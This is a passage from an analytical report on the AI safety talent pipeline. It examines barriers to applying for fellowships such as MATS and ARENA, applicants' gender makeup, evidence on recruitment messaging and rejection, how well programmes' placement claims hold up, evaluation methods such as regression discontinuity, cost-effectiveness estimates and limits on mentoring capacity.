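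Some of these applicants may also lack something employers need. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* suggests that people with the right skills may fail because they don't understand AI safety well enough, or can't show that they do. But several participants in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years. If both are right, employers are turning people down for generalist jobs because they lack knowledge they could gain in weeks.

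### Distance, money and time

Aleksei Khvostov, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that mid-career people from outside the English-speaking world face obstacles they can't remove themselves. Much of the field's material is written for readers who know American and British career norms, the culture of effective altruism and a particular style of public reasoning. Translating the material wouldn't provide this background. Khvostov presents this as a gap worth discussing and doesn't estimate how many people it affects.

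People outside the main hubs also have to move. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* was written by a MATS fellow who lived in South Africa and applied to every fellowship then open. Several programmes rejected them before MATS accepted them. The following Monday they resigned from their job and told their landlady they would leave in six weeks. Someone with a child at school or a sick parent might have had to refuse the place.

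The bootcamp ARENA selected 35 people from about 570 applicants for its summer 2026 programme in London and gave them about six weeks' notice. Eight of the 35 (23%) couldn't come because of personal circumstances. They had passed a coding test and done an interview, so they probably expected to be able to attend. People who knew they couldn't spend five weeks in London had little reason to apply.

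ARENA advertises in narrow channels, such as the 80,000 Hours job board and its own mailing list, because it wants people who already know something about AI safety. Able programmers who have never come across these channels don't know about the high bar, so it doesn't discourage them.

Applying also takes time. yeedrag spent about 61 hours on seven applications, counting a coding test shared by two programmes once. A student can fit that into an autumn more easily than a parent with a full-time job. Some organisers were also careless. One programme invited everyone to its second round by mistake, sent rejections an hour later and repeated the rejections the following week. yeedrag knew people who were quite upset by this. Another programme sent a rejection email that showed the recipients who else it had turned down.

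### Where rejected applicants go

Nobody seems to have followed a whole group of rejected applicants. When someone asked on a forum what happens to people who just miss the funding bar, the best answer came from a person who knew a few of them. Many were software engineers or were living on short grants while they studied, and a couple had started master's degrees or doctorates. The answer left out people who had stopped engaging with AI safety, who matter most to the question of whether high bars drive people away. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes a dataset of more than 600 people, but all of them had got into a fellowship.

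A comment under *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships* shows that a rejected applicant can still end up doing related work. The commenter had applied to every advertised fellowship for at least five years without getting into any, but was advising decision-makers at large technology organisations on AI safety. Politicians had also cited the commenter's work in parliament twice in the previous year.

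MATS data give a rough idea of how many people reapply. The programme's sixth to ninth cohorts drew 4,812 completed applications, according to the MATS analysis *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, and 567 applicants to the tenth said they had applied before. That is one returning applicant for every eight or nine earlier applications, but some people applied several times, so the earlier applications came from fewer than 4,812 people. Those who didn't reapply may have got in, found a job, joined another programme or given up, and the figures don't show how many did each.

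### Who applies to MATS and ARENA

If high bars and talk of exceptional talent put off some groups more than others, the effect might appear in who applies. The best figures are on gender. The table, based on the MATS analysis *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, shows the share of applicants whom mentors judged good enough.

| MATS cohort | Applicants with gender recorded | Share who were women | Women who passed | Men who passed |
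|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 517 | 24% | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| 8 | 845 | 27% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| 9 | 700 | 29% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 1,373 | 31% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

Seven of the 26 people who finished ARENA in summer 2026 were women, compared with ten of 29 in the previous cohort. Women made up 29.4% of people who listed AI engineering skills on LinkedIn in 2025 (World Economic Forum, 2025). So MATS attracts women in about the same proportion as the occupation it mostly recruits from. It may still lose women who would be good at the work but have never listed an AI skill.

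Pass rates provide a second, indirect test. If women held themselves to a stricter standard than men before applying, the women who applied should be stronger on average and pass more often. Over the four cohorts, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men passed, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is mild evidence against a large difference in how strictly men and women screen themselves. It isn't conclusive, because mentors who judged women more harshly could hide such a difference, and about two-fifths of applications have no gender recorded. The test also can't detect the effect of messages that put off men and women equally.

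A better method is to compare applicants with everyone who could have applied. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, commissioned a profile of all the UK postdoctoral researchers eligible for its early-career fellowships. Those who applied between 2018 and 2020 were less diverse in gender and ethnicity than the eligible group (Royal Society, 2025). This kind of comparison shows that some groups are underrepresented among applicants, but not why. It would be harder to do for an AI safety fellowship, because almost anyone with technical ability is eligible.

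### Fields that prize brilliance

The best-known evidence that a field's talk of genius keeps people out comes from universities. Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues asked 1,820 academics and graduate students in 30 disciplines whether success in their own subject depends on brilliance. Subjects whose members put more weight on brilliance, such as physics and philosophy, award a smaller share of their doctorates to women than subjects like psychology. Princeton University's *Women seen as lacking natural 'brilliance' may explain underrepresentation in academia* (2015) summarises the researchers' proposed explanation, that women are stereotyped as lacking this kind of talent.

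Subjects also differ in other ways that could explain the pattern. In *Comment on "Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines"*, Ginther and Kahn added scores from the entrance test for American graduate schools to the analysis. They concluded that the share of women depends on how mathematical a subject is and that beliefs about innate ability are irrelevant. In their *Response to Comment*, Cimpian and Leslie objected that the variables in this analysis were too closely correlated to separate their effects. In analyses that avoided the problem, beliefs about brilliance still predicted the gender gap. In *Factors Influencing High School Students' Interest in pSTEM*, students rated how much brilliance 21 fields require, and their ratings had a correlation of −0.60 with women's share of doctorates. But the students may have absorbed the reputation of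 subjects that men already dominate.

Experiments can test the effect of a recruitment message separately from the subject of the work. Lourenco, Novick and colleagues (2026), in *Gender representation begets gender representation*, showed 194 people an advert for an invented job. One version asked for a high IQ and natural intelligence, and the other for dedication and a strong work ethic. Women were less interested in the job when the advert asked for intelligence, while the wording had no reliable effect on men's interest.

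In another experiment, with 399 people, the advert also said either that 75% of the company's employees were men or that 75% were women. The gender mix mattered more to women than the wording did. They expected to feel more at home in a mostly female company whose advert asked for brilliance than in a mostly male one whose advert asked for dedication. In the mostly male company, the wording made no reliable difference to how much at home women expected to feel. Overall, participants were slightly less interested when the advert asked for brilliance.

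AI safety programmes with two male applicants for every female one are more like the mostly male company in the study. The results suggest that removing talk of genius from their adverts would help a little, and that women would respond more to seeing other women there. But the participants were rating imaginary jobs online, and someone worried about catastrophe from AI may care less about the tone of an advert.

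### Stating the bar clearly

The common claim that men apply for a job when they meet 60% of the qualifications, and women only when they meet all of them, is unsubstantiated, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts* (2022). There is better evidence for a weaker claim. In *When to Apply?* (2021), Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni found in laboratory and field experiments that women saw themselves as less qualified for demanding work in fields associated with men. The women had lower opinions of their own ability and different beliefs about where the bar was.

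The second belief is easier to change. In a field experiment on the freelancing website Upwork, researchers told some workers more precisely what qualifications the job required. *Whether to Apply*, the published version, reports that this made qualified women more likely to apply, while the effects on men were mixed. So a high bar needn't put off people who meet it, provided they can tell that they do. This is the best experimental support for the complaint that fellowships lose good applicants by seeming impossible to get into.

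Information about competition can encourage people to apply. The economist Laura Gee ran an experiment on LinkedIn with about two million job seekers and 100,000 adverts, reported in *The More you Know*. People who saw how many others had already started an application were 2–5% more likely to start or finish one themselves, and showing the number brought in more women. Tufts University's *Telling job seekers how many other people have applied increases applications* (2018) adds that this happened whether the number was high or low. Seeing many other applicants may reassure people that a job is worth having. However, LinkedIn didn't show acceptance rates, and a rate of 3% is more daunting than a count of applicants.

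Employers may struggle to describe the bar for a job that has no standard qualifications. In the discussion of Marais's post, West described the problems with different ways of advertising a job for a highly skilled generalist. "Senior" puts off talented young people. "Apply if you can do this" tends to become a test of self-confidence, and "apply if you have done this" excludes anyone who would be doing it for the first time. Research fellowships have a similar problem because they are meant for people who will do good research but mostly haven't done any yet.

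Clearer adverts should also reduce some people's interest. Another participant, who had broad experience in human resources, would apply for a vaguely advertised manager role but not for a specialist role whose advert listed the required legal and pay expertise. If the employer needs that expertise, the clearer advert saves both sides time.

### Scientists who just missed a grant

The strongest evidence on how rejection affects people already in a field comes from a study of American medical researchers. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, studied junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for a major National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant, worth $1.3 million over five years on average. The NIH decides largely by score, so applicants just above and just below the cut-off are very similar. They compared 561 narrow winners with 623 near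 misses. Before the decision, the two groups did not differ measurably in publications, citations or nine other characteristics.

Wang and colleagues estimate that, in the decade after the decision, narrowly missing the grant carried a 12.6% chance of dropping out of the NIH system for good. Some of those people may have continued doing research with other funding or in industry. The near misses who stayed published about as many papers each as the winners. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited for their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

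The near misses still did better after Wang and colleagues allowed for the obvious explanation, that the weaker scientists among them had left. They removed winners from the comparison until both groups had lost the same share of people, choosing those with the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall, which makes the remaining winners look better. They conclude that rejection probably caused some people to do better work, perhaps by making them try harder, although they found no change in topics, collaborators or institutions that could explain the improvement.

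Critics of high bars can cite the people who left, and defenders can cite the success of those who stayed, but judging whether rejection helped or harmed science as a whole requires counting both. If 80 of every 100 winners and 67 of every 100 near misses remained active, and each published ten papers, then at the rates above the winners would produce about 106 highly cited papers and the near misses about 108. If only 60 winners and 47 near misses remained, the totals would be about 80 and 76. In both cases, the gain among those who stayed roughly offsets the loss of those who left. The study doesn't recommend putting obstacles in people's way, because only those who stay in science can benefit from a setback.

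These scientists were also much further along than most fellowship applicants, with years of training, a job and publications. The NIH sends applicants scores and reviewers' comments, while many AI safety applicants get a standard letter. Very few AI safety applicants are near misses. In summer 2026, only about 63 of the 2,203 MATS applicants were ranked by a mentor but got no offer. The study can't show how someone with no track record responds to a rejection that doesn't say how close they came, but there is little reason to expect them to be more resilient.

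### What a large pool can hide

Applications to MATS more than doubled between its seventh and tenth cohorts, so defenders of selectivity can reasonably say that low odds haven't stopped people from applying. But growing interest in AI could have raised the total even while blunt messages drove some people away, and a count of applicants doesn't show who decided not to apply.

A programme would hardly notice if it were discouraging people from applying. In the earlier example of 2,203 applicants for 126 places, with a correlation of 0.5 between selection scores and ability, the average fellow's ability is 1.0 standard deviation above the average of the full pool. If discouraging messages had put off a random tenth of the applicants, that figure would fall only to 0.98. If they had put off a random half, it would still be about 0.85. The programme would still fill every place with good people,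 but more than a thousand people, including about 60 of the best 126, would never have applied.

A programme loses more if the best people are the most easily put off. They may be, if they know more about what they lack or have other good offers. But able people have usually had more encouragement, which could make them harder to put off. None of the evidence from AI safety settles which is more common. The loss to the field also depends on whether the people who stayed away would have found mentors and jobs.

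### Whether friction tests commitment

Some people think a difficult route into the field is useful. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a post from August 2026, suggests finding accomplished mid-career people, inviting them to a short workshop and helping them move into the field. A commenter replied that the present obstacles may be good because they select for commitment, then partly withdrew this because family commitments can stop someone however much they care. The commenter still thought such filters were underrated and warned against removing obstacles before understanding what they do.

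Programmes have good reason to want commitment from fellows, who might otherwise use their training to make AI more powerful. The argument is weaker for other jobs because, as one reader of Marais's post observed, a web designer or personnel manager is unlikely to do much damage that way. Still, a committed employee is less likely to leave for better pay, which matters in any small organisation.

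Six months of unpaid work tends to put off people who care less, but it also puts off people who can't pay their rent without a salary. Suppose 400 equally able people want to enter the field. Half are strongly committed and half have enough savings to work unpaid, in the combinations below. The completion rates are invented.

| Group of 100 people | Number who complete six unpaid months |
|---|---|
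| Committed, with savings | 80 |
| Committed, without savings | 20 |
| Less committed, with savings | 30 |
| Less committed, without savings | 5 |

Of the 135 people who get through, 74% are committed, up from half at the start, so an employer would see that the filter works. But 81% of those who get through have savings, which the employer wasn't trying to select for, and half of the 200 committed people didn't get through. The filter would measure commitment better if differences in wealth were smaller or the ordeal were shorter.

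The need for money pushes people out. A generalist who replied to Marais had a career mentor who was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need to earn an income. The generalist had also watched other talented professionals spend months learning and volunteering, then lose heart at the slow pace and leave for other sectors. The mid-career proposal, however, argued that successful professionals show commitment by giving up a secure, well-paid career, even if someone else handles the paperwork. That is a fair reply, although a pay cut is a smaller sacrifice for someone who is already rich.

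Programmes can ask about commitment more directly. ARENA interviews applicants, and one of its two main criteria is how likely they are to pursue safety work rather than general AI development. A long record of voluntary work is harder to fake than interview answers. But volunteering one evening a week for a year can show as much persistence as working for six months without pay, and far more people can afford to do it.

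Marais accepted that it might be reasonable to select people who can live with uncertainty, since the field depends on a few donors. That is a good reason to tell applicants that a job may last only as long as its grant, but a weaker one for expecting them to work without pay beforehand, because someone who can't go six months without a salary may manage well on a one-year contract.

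## What training programmes have produced

Encouraging more capable people to apply does little good if programmes mostly admit people who would have done equally well without them. Programmes usually report a placement rate, the share of their alumni who now work in AI safety. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited what 17 programmes have published about their results and found that only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their figures. The highest rates tended to appear in the least detailed documents. LASR Labs reports its 90% rate only in recruitment posts, and the Talos Fellowship reports its 70% rate (58 of 83 alumni) only in an appeal for donations.

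### Open courses

BlueDot Impact's courses take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time. Beginners can prepare for the technical course with a two-hour online introduction, according to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*. BlueDot advertises that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months". Thomas-Walters points out that it doesn't define an impactful role, give the number of graduates behind the percentage or explain its method. BlueDot also says that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and that only hundreds now work to make AI go well, whereas a quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500. Perhaps many of the 10,000 never finished a course, or many of the impactful roles have nothing to do with AI, but either would make the 25% less impressive than it sounds.

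BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* covers an older course in much more detail. BlueDot offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, at a cost of roughly £440 each. It judged from their applications that 18 already worked on AI safety. In 2024 it surveyed the alumni, looked up all 342 online, and counted 123 (36%) working on AI safety more or less full time.

BlueDot also checked the 105 newcomers' plans from before the course, and 85 had written that they wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had different plans or none, and BlueDot believes that most of them wouldn't be in the field without the course. So although the course had a 36% placement rate, it clearly redirected at most about 6% of the people it accepted.

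Even that figure depends on a guess about what people would otherwise have done. ChatGPT came out later in 2022 and got many people interested in AI who had never thought about it, so some of the 20 might have joined anyway. But some of the 85 would presumably have moved into other work without the course's help. BlueDot also kept poor attendance records that year, and some of the 342 may have gone to very few sessions.

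### Part-time projects

AI Safety Camp puts people into online teams that work on a research project for a few weeks. It accepts less experienced project leaders than MATS does, so it can take more people. One edition had 130 participants on 26 projects. The camp costs between $60,000 and $300,000 a year to run, or roughly $600 to $3,000 per participant, assuming 100 participants.

AI Safety Camp is the only one of the 17 programmes that has commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* examined the publications of 101 people from three of the online camps. Of these, 21 had first published on AI after the camp, not counting their camp project. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 8% of the 101, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

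Only 24 of 249 alumni answered Arb's survey. Four of them (17% of respondents, but under 2% of all alumni) called the camp pivotal, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Arb estimated, with 70% confidence, that 5–10% of participants become safety researchers who wouldn't have done so without the camp.

Arb isn't a fully independent judge, because its directors are alumni of the camp and commented on the draft along with the organisers. Still, the lead investigator had expected to find almost nobody whose path had really changed, but found several clear examples. The lack of a comparison group is a greater weakness, because some people who took an interest in AI safety in those years and never attended a camp must also have gone on to publish.

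Results from SPAR, another part-time programme, are harder to assess. When Thomas-Walters wrote, SPAR's parent organisation, Kairos, had just raised $50 million based on a retrospective of around 80 people, which Kairos itself called shallow.

### A month of technical training

All 26 people who finished ARENA's summer 2026 bootcamp answered surveys at the start and the end. Over the five weeks, their average rating of their own skill in testing language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of ten, and in reinforcement learning from 3.0 to 6.0. They estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn on their own what ARENA taught in the first four weeks. The fifth week was for projects.

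By that estimate, the course saved them five or six weeks. One participant thought time saved was the wrong measure, because ARENA's main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn the material at all. If this was true of others, the estimate is too low. But these are participants' opinions of their own progress at the end of a course they enjoyed, and ARENA reports no test of their skills.

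The bootcamp's immediate effect on jobs was small. Six participants had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them because of people or opportunities they found during the course. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", although neither had a job yet. Earlier courses were similar. Eight people finished ARENA's fifth course with confirmed offers, but most already had them when they arrived. After ARENA's seventh, four were in hiring processes, one as a direct result of the course. Surveys on the last day will miss jobs that people get later, so a follow-up after a year would be more useful.

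ARENA covers travel and housing but pays no stipend. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of about $1 million to the programme. If that paid for three courses of 30 people, each place cost around $11,000, but the true figure could be well above or below that. ARENA considers its bootcamp among the most cost-effective in the field, partly because it is so selective that everyone on it has the potential to contribute. But such people are also more likely to enter the field without ARENA.

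### MATS and its alumni

MATS spends far more on each person. According to MATS, its summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks and gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and travel. About three-quarters of fellows stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months. A place therefore costs well over $27,000, not counting staff and mentors' time.

In 2026, MATS told prospective applicants that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. In a call for applications earlier that year, it had given about the same percentages for all alumni. Leaving out recent graduates is reasonable, because people need time to find work.

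In a 2024 MATS survey, 72 alumni of its first four programmes replied, or 46% of those eligible. MATS reported that 49% of them had jobs or internships in alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. If the 85 or so others had replied, the combined 78% could have been anywhere from 36% to 90%. The later figure of 80% suggests that non-response didn't distort the result much.

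Most respondents (78%) also said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. This is weak evidence of the programme's effect, since anyone who isn't sure can answer "possibly". Only 10% thought MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months. Not everyone benefited from the programme. One former machine-learning engineer thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, and another alumnus came away feeling they had no place in the field.

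The best evidence of MATS's value is probably the organisations that came out of it, which a placement rate would not capture. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, had already paused his doctorate and won a grant for safety research before he joined MATS, so he was going to work in AI safety anyway. But he says in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", because the programme gave him time to develop a research agenda and introduced him to his first colleagues.

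### Skill or credential

In 2025, 123 alumni from the first to the eighth cohorts answered another MATS survey, which asked how the programme had helped them.

| What alumni credited | Mentions |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Something else | 6 |

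Skill came first in these results, but the written summary wrongly lists connections and CVs as dominant, with skill further down. The CV, the reference and connections together account for 75 of the 126 mentions, though some alumni may have named more than one of them.

Responding to the survey was voluntary, and successful alumni were probably more willing to do so. The employment data also look unreliable. For the 106 respondents from the fourth cohort onwards, the figures in the results table work out to about 95% at AI safety organisations and 81% at companies building the most advanced AI, which is possible only if most people were counted under both headings. The summary gives a different range for safety organisations, of 50% to 80% or more.

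Respondents to other surveys also cited skills most often. In the 2024 MATS survey, 49% said the programme had improved their skills and 38% that it had given them credentials employers recognise. When ARENA asked its 26 participants for the most valuable thing they had gained, 18 mentioned skills or knowledge, 12 connections, five confidence and four career prospects. These surveys probably understate the value of the credential, because alumni rarely find out why an employer picked them, and most people would rather attribute a job offer to their ability than to a line on their CV.

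Whether programmes should grow depends partly on whether they mainly teach skills or award credentials. If they mainly teach skills, another 100 places give 100 more people useful skills, which are no less useful because others have them too. Extra places help much less if programmes mainly award credentials, because a fellowship doesn't help an employer choose between two of its graduates, and people who narrowly missed a place fall further behind.

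A credential still has some value to the field. A reader of Thomas-Walters's audit pointed out that programmes save employers work by screening candidates, and Thomas-Walters agreed that this could be worthwhile even if everyone a programme placed would have got a job anyway. Hiring managers could estimate how much work it would have taken them to find the same person. It might be a lot for an employer with hundreds of applications to read.

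Programmes also encourage people, which needn't take many resources. One alumnus of AI Safety Camp, commenting on Arb's assessment, said the camp had mainly given them a "hero licence", meaning social encouragement and less uncertainty about whether to try. They guessed that perhaps a quarter of their cohort had needed this. Organisers could offer some of the same encouragement to promising applicants who don't get a place.

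### What people say influenced them

In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, 329 people already working in the field each listed their top four influences, without a menu to choose from. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the foundation's capacity-building team was funding. The most common answers were university groups (25%), 80,000 Hours (20%), effective altruism conferences (12%) and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky (11%). BlueDot's main online course and MATS were each named by 2%.

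Besides the uneven sampling, Bergal warns that knowing who was asking may have led people to think of organisations the foundation funds. Most of the influences also date from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and small.

The sample also included only people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so the survey can't show how many people went through the same programmes and then did something else. If a student group reaches 50 times as many people as a fellowship, 12 times as many people could name it even though it has less effect on each of them.

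A major influence also isn't always decisive. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, says a career grant and the GovAI fellowship were very important to his career. He thinks they made him useful much sooner, but that he would probably have got into the field eventually without them. He could honestly name both in a survey like this one, even though neither probably added a person to the field.

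### Why a high placement rate can mean little

Selective programmes choose people who are likely to succeed, so their graduates would do well even if the programme taught them nothing. Suppose a selective fellowship and an open course each have 100 places, with these invented results:

| Per 100 places | Selective fellowship | Open course |
|---|---|---|
| Working in AI safety two years later | 80 | 35 |
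| Would have been there without the programme | 72 | 15 |
| Added by the programme | 8 | 20 |

The fellowship has more than twice the course's placement rate, but the course adds two and a half times as many people.

The comparison is closer if speed counts. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and isn't trying to be the only reason they get hired. Suppose each added person works for ten years, and people who would have entered anyway start a year sooner because of the fellowship or six months sooner because of the course. The fellowship then adds 152 years of work and the course about 208. The fellowship does more good per place if a year of a fellow's work is worth more than about 1.4 times a year of a course graduate's. Defenders of selectivity would expect the difference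 to be at least that large.

Thomas-Walters thinks MATS's results may partly reflect whom it selects, because 30% of the alumni in its 2024 survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people that keen would probably have found another way into alignment research. This is suggestive, but being willing to take MATS's mentoring unpaid isn't the same as being able to manage without it. In a comment on Arb's assessment, MATS described the alternative to its programme as moving to a research hub and hoping a mentor answers your emails.

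Programmes that feed into each other also count the same successes. Another reader of Arb Research's assessment left a job, joined AI Safety Camp while taking an introductory AI safety course, attended MATS twice and then became an independent researcher. All three programmes can include this person in their placement rates. If each also divides its costs by its number of successes, a funder who adds up the results will think the money produced three researchers.

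A placement can also leave the field no larger if the programme only changed who got the job. Thomas-Walters found almost no evidence on how often this happens. The closest evidence came from 80,000 Hours, which noted that in 15 of its headhunting cases the employer hired someone they hadn't otherwise been considering. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this candidate hadn't applied.

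### How to find out what a programme adds

The simplest improvement would be to follow rejected applicants as well as graduates. Programmes already have their contact details, and many of their outcomes are visible on LinkedIn or in conference proceedings. One reader proposed paying rejected applicants $50 each to answer a short survey. Comparing graduates with all rejected applicants would overstate the programme's effect, because it picked the people it thought were best. But if graduates still did no better than the people it rejected, that would be evidence against the programme's effectiveness.

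Comparing only the people just above and just below the cut-off removes most of that advantage. This is the idea behind the study of near misses for American medical research grants, and Thomas-Walters recommends a version called regression discontinuity. It would work like this:

1. Take each applicant's selection score and the cut-off for a place.
2. Choose an outcome before looking at any results, such as working full time on AI safety 18 months later.
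3. Plot the outcome against the score. The share of people in the field should rise gradually on both sides of the cut-off, because better applicants do better anyway.
4. Look for a sudden jump at the cut-off. If the share climbs to 40% just below it and starts at 50% just above it, the programme has raised these people's chances by about ten percentage points.

This works even if selection scores are inaccurate, as long as the scores determine who gets in and neither applicants nor staff can push particular people over the cutoff. It is harder to apply to MATS, because no single score determines who gets a place.

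The main difficulty is small sample sizes. Even a simple comparison of two groups needs about 390 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50% at the usual significance level. Detecting a difference between 40% and 60% takes about 100 in each, and regression discontinuity needs more. ARENA takes about 30 people at a time. Thomas-Walters therefore wants programmes to pool their data, which would require them to agree on outcomes and either get applicants' consent or find another legal basis for using their records. A small study that finds no clear effect wouldn't show that a programme doesn't work.

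Applicants who don't get into one fellowship may also get into another. The study would then measure how much better MATS is than the programme they attended instead, and two excellent programmes could each appear to add nothing.

Some readers doubted that people near the cut-off are the ones who matter. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, said it runs each bootcamp mainly for the best three of about 15 participants, and expects those three often to have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive people are also the most likely to enter the field without help. That is probably true, but Hobbhahn's case suggests that a programme can make a great difference to what such people do once they enter. A funder could learn from a study at the cut-off whether to pay for a 61st place, but would learn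 much less about whether the first ten were worthwhile.

Random allocation would give the clearest evidence of a programme's effect. A programme could admit its obvious favourites, then draw lots for the remaining places among applicants it can't confidently rank. With 40 such applicants and 20 places, the winners and losers would on average differ only in whether they took part, though it would take many rounds to build up a large enough sample. One reader suggested explaining the lottery in advance and giving the losers a certificate saying they had been good enough. The certificate might also help to separate the effect of the credential from that of the training, because the losers would get some of the credential without the training.

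Kidd objected to randomising at MATS. He thinks AI will match human abilities within a few years, and that slightly worse fellows could waste the best mentors' time. Mentors are also unpaid and choose their own fellows, so MATS can't make them accept someone chosen at random. Its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. The objection about wasting mentors' time is weaker when applicants really are hard to tell apart, but the objection that mentors choose their own fellows would be difficult to overcome. Neither applies to a study of past applicants, as Thomas-Walters pointed out, because nobody would have to take a fellow they didn't want.

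None of the 17 programmes had published a study of any of these kinds, and none had set its outcome measures before a cohort began. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact, but it hasn't released them. The audit prompted ML4Good to publish its own assessment, with a response rate and a full cost per outcome. ML4Good aims to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

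A retrospective study would take so little effort that a programme could run one privately and publish the results only if they were favourable. One reader therefore wanted programmes to state publicly, before starting, which outcomes they would use and how they would analyse them, and to have someone who doesn't know which applicants were admitted judge the results.

### Estimates of cost-effectiveness

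Without such studies, estimates of cost-effectiveness depend on guesses about what participants would otherwise have done. The most elaborate estimate comes from the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a 2023 model. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of work done now by a machine-learning research scientist of average ability, on a topic as relevant to safety as making AI systems robust to deliberate attacks.

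The model's simplest example is an imaginary programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years, which gives 1.16 expected years per student and 11.6 in total. The programme therefore produces 58 research years per $1 million, assuming that none of the students would have done relevant research without it. If half would have done it anyway, the result falls to 29.

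The full model adjusts for ability, choice of topic, productivity, people leaving the field and the lower value of later research.

| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for secondary-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Undergraduate course in machine-learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
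| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Paying a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Paying an established scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

One year of a scientist's work counts as 84 because the model assumes that the scientist is ten times as able as average and moves from an irrelevant topic to one ten times as relevant as the standard. Someone who thinks either factor of ten is too high would rate the training programmes much higher relative to the scientist's work.

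The Center for AI Safety says that it made up most of the inputs after "a short moment of thought" and then adjusted them for consistency, and that it didn't discuss the figures for Atlas with the organisers. It assumes that research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, so work done in ten years counts for about a tenth as much as work done today. The student group ranks first of the four student programmes at a very high discount rate and joint last at a very low one. Switching between two reasonable views about which topics matter can change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold. The model is useful for showing which assumptions affect the results most, but the ranking in the table isn't good evidence of which programmes to fund.

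Arb Research made a simpler estimate for AI Safety Camp. If the camp costs $60,000 to $300,000 for 100 people and 5–10% of them become researchers who otherwise wouldn't have, each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000. Arb thought $12,000 to $30,000 most plausible. In the comments, an Arb investigator tried converting this into research years. At $30,000 per researcher and ten years of work each, the camp would produce 333 research years per $1 million. Discounting later work by 20% a year and assuming that only half of the recruits become scientists cut this to about 75, and a three-year delay before they start would halve that.

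The same method gives about £7,500 per added person for BlueDot's 2022 course, if all 20 people who had no prior plans to enter the field joined because of it. MATS has no comparable estimate of how many people it adds. Its stipend and computing budget alone would come to $270,000 per added person if one fellow in ten entered the field because of the programme, and $54,000 if half did. Neither figure includes the value of getting the other fellows started sooner, or of an organisation like Apollo.

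These figures cover only the cost of bringing someone into the field. Arb estimated from one fund's grants that supporting an independent safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year. If a government or company pays that, the funder that paid for the training gets the research at no further cost. If the same funder has to pay it, five years of research cost $400,000, far more than the $30,000 spent on producing the researcher.

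## Whether the field can supervise and employ those it trains

Someone who finishes a fellowship still needs a salary and usually a few more years of supervision. Training more people leads to more useful work if the field can provide both; otherwise, the extra graduates mostly compete for the same jobs.

### What employers say they lack

In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. A shortage of senior people who could supervise others was a major obstacle to growth for technical organisations. Even a well-funded organisation can't take many juniors, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few before quality suffers. Employers therefore hold out for people who can choose their own research questions and need little help, most of whom are already experienced. Some larger organisations did have room to supervise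 newcomers, but internal limits on staff numbers stopped them from hiring.

When AI companies need people to build safety methods into their products, they mostly choose their own engineers, who already know the systems. Fellowship graduates have a better chance at the companies' research posts.

These are impressions from conversations with organisations MATS picked, so they don't show how many juniors a senior researcher can supervise or how many organisations are short of supervisors. MATS had also interviewed 31 people in early 2024, partly to test the common claim that the field lacks research leaders, and concluded that this held mainly for mid-sized organisations.

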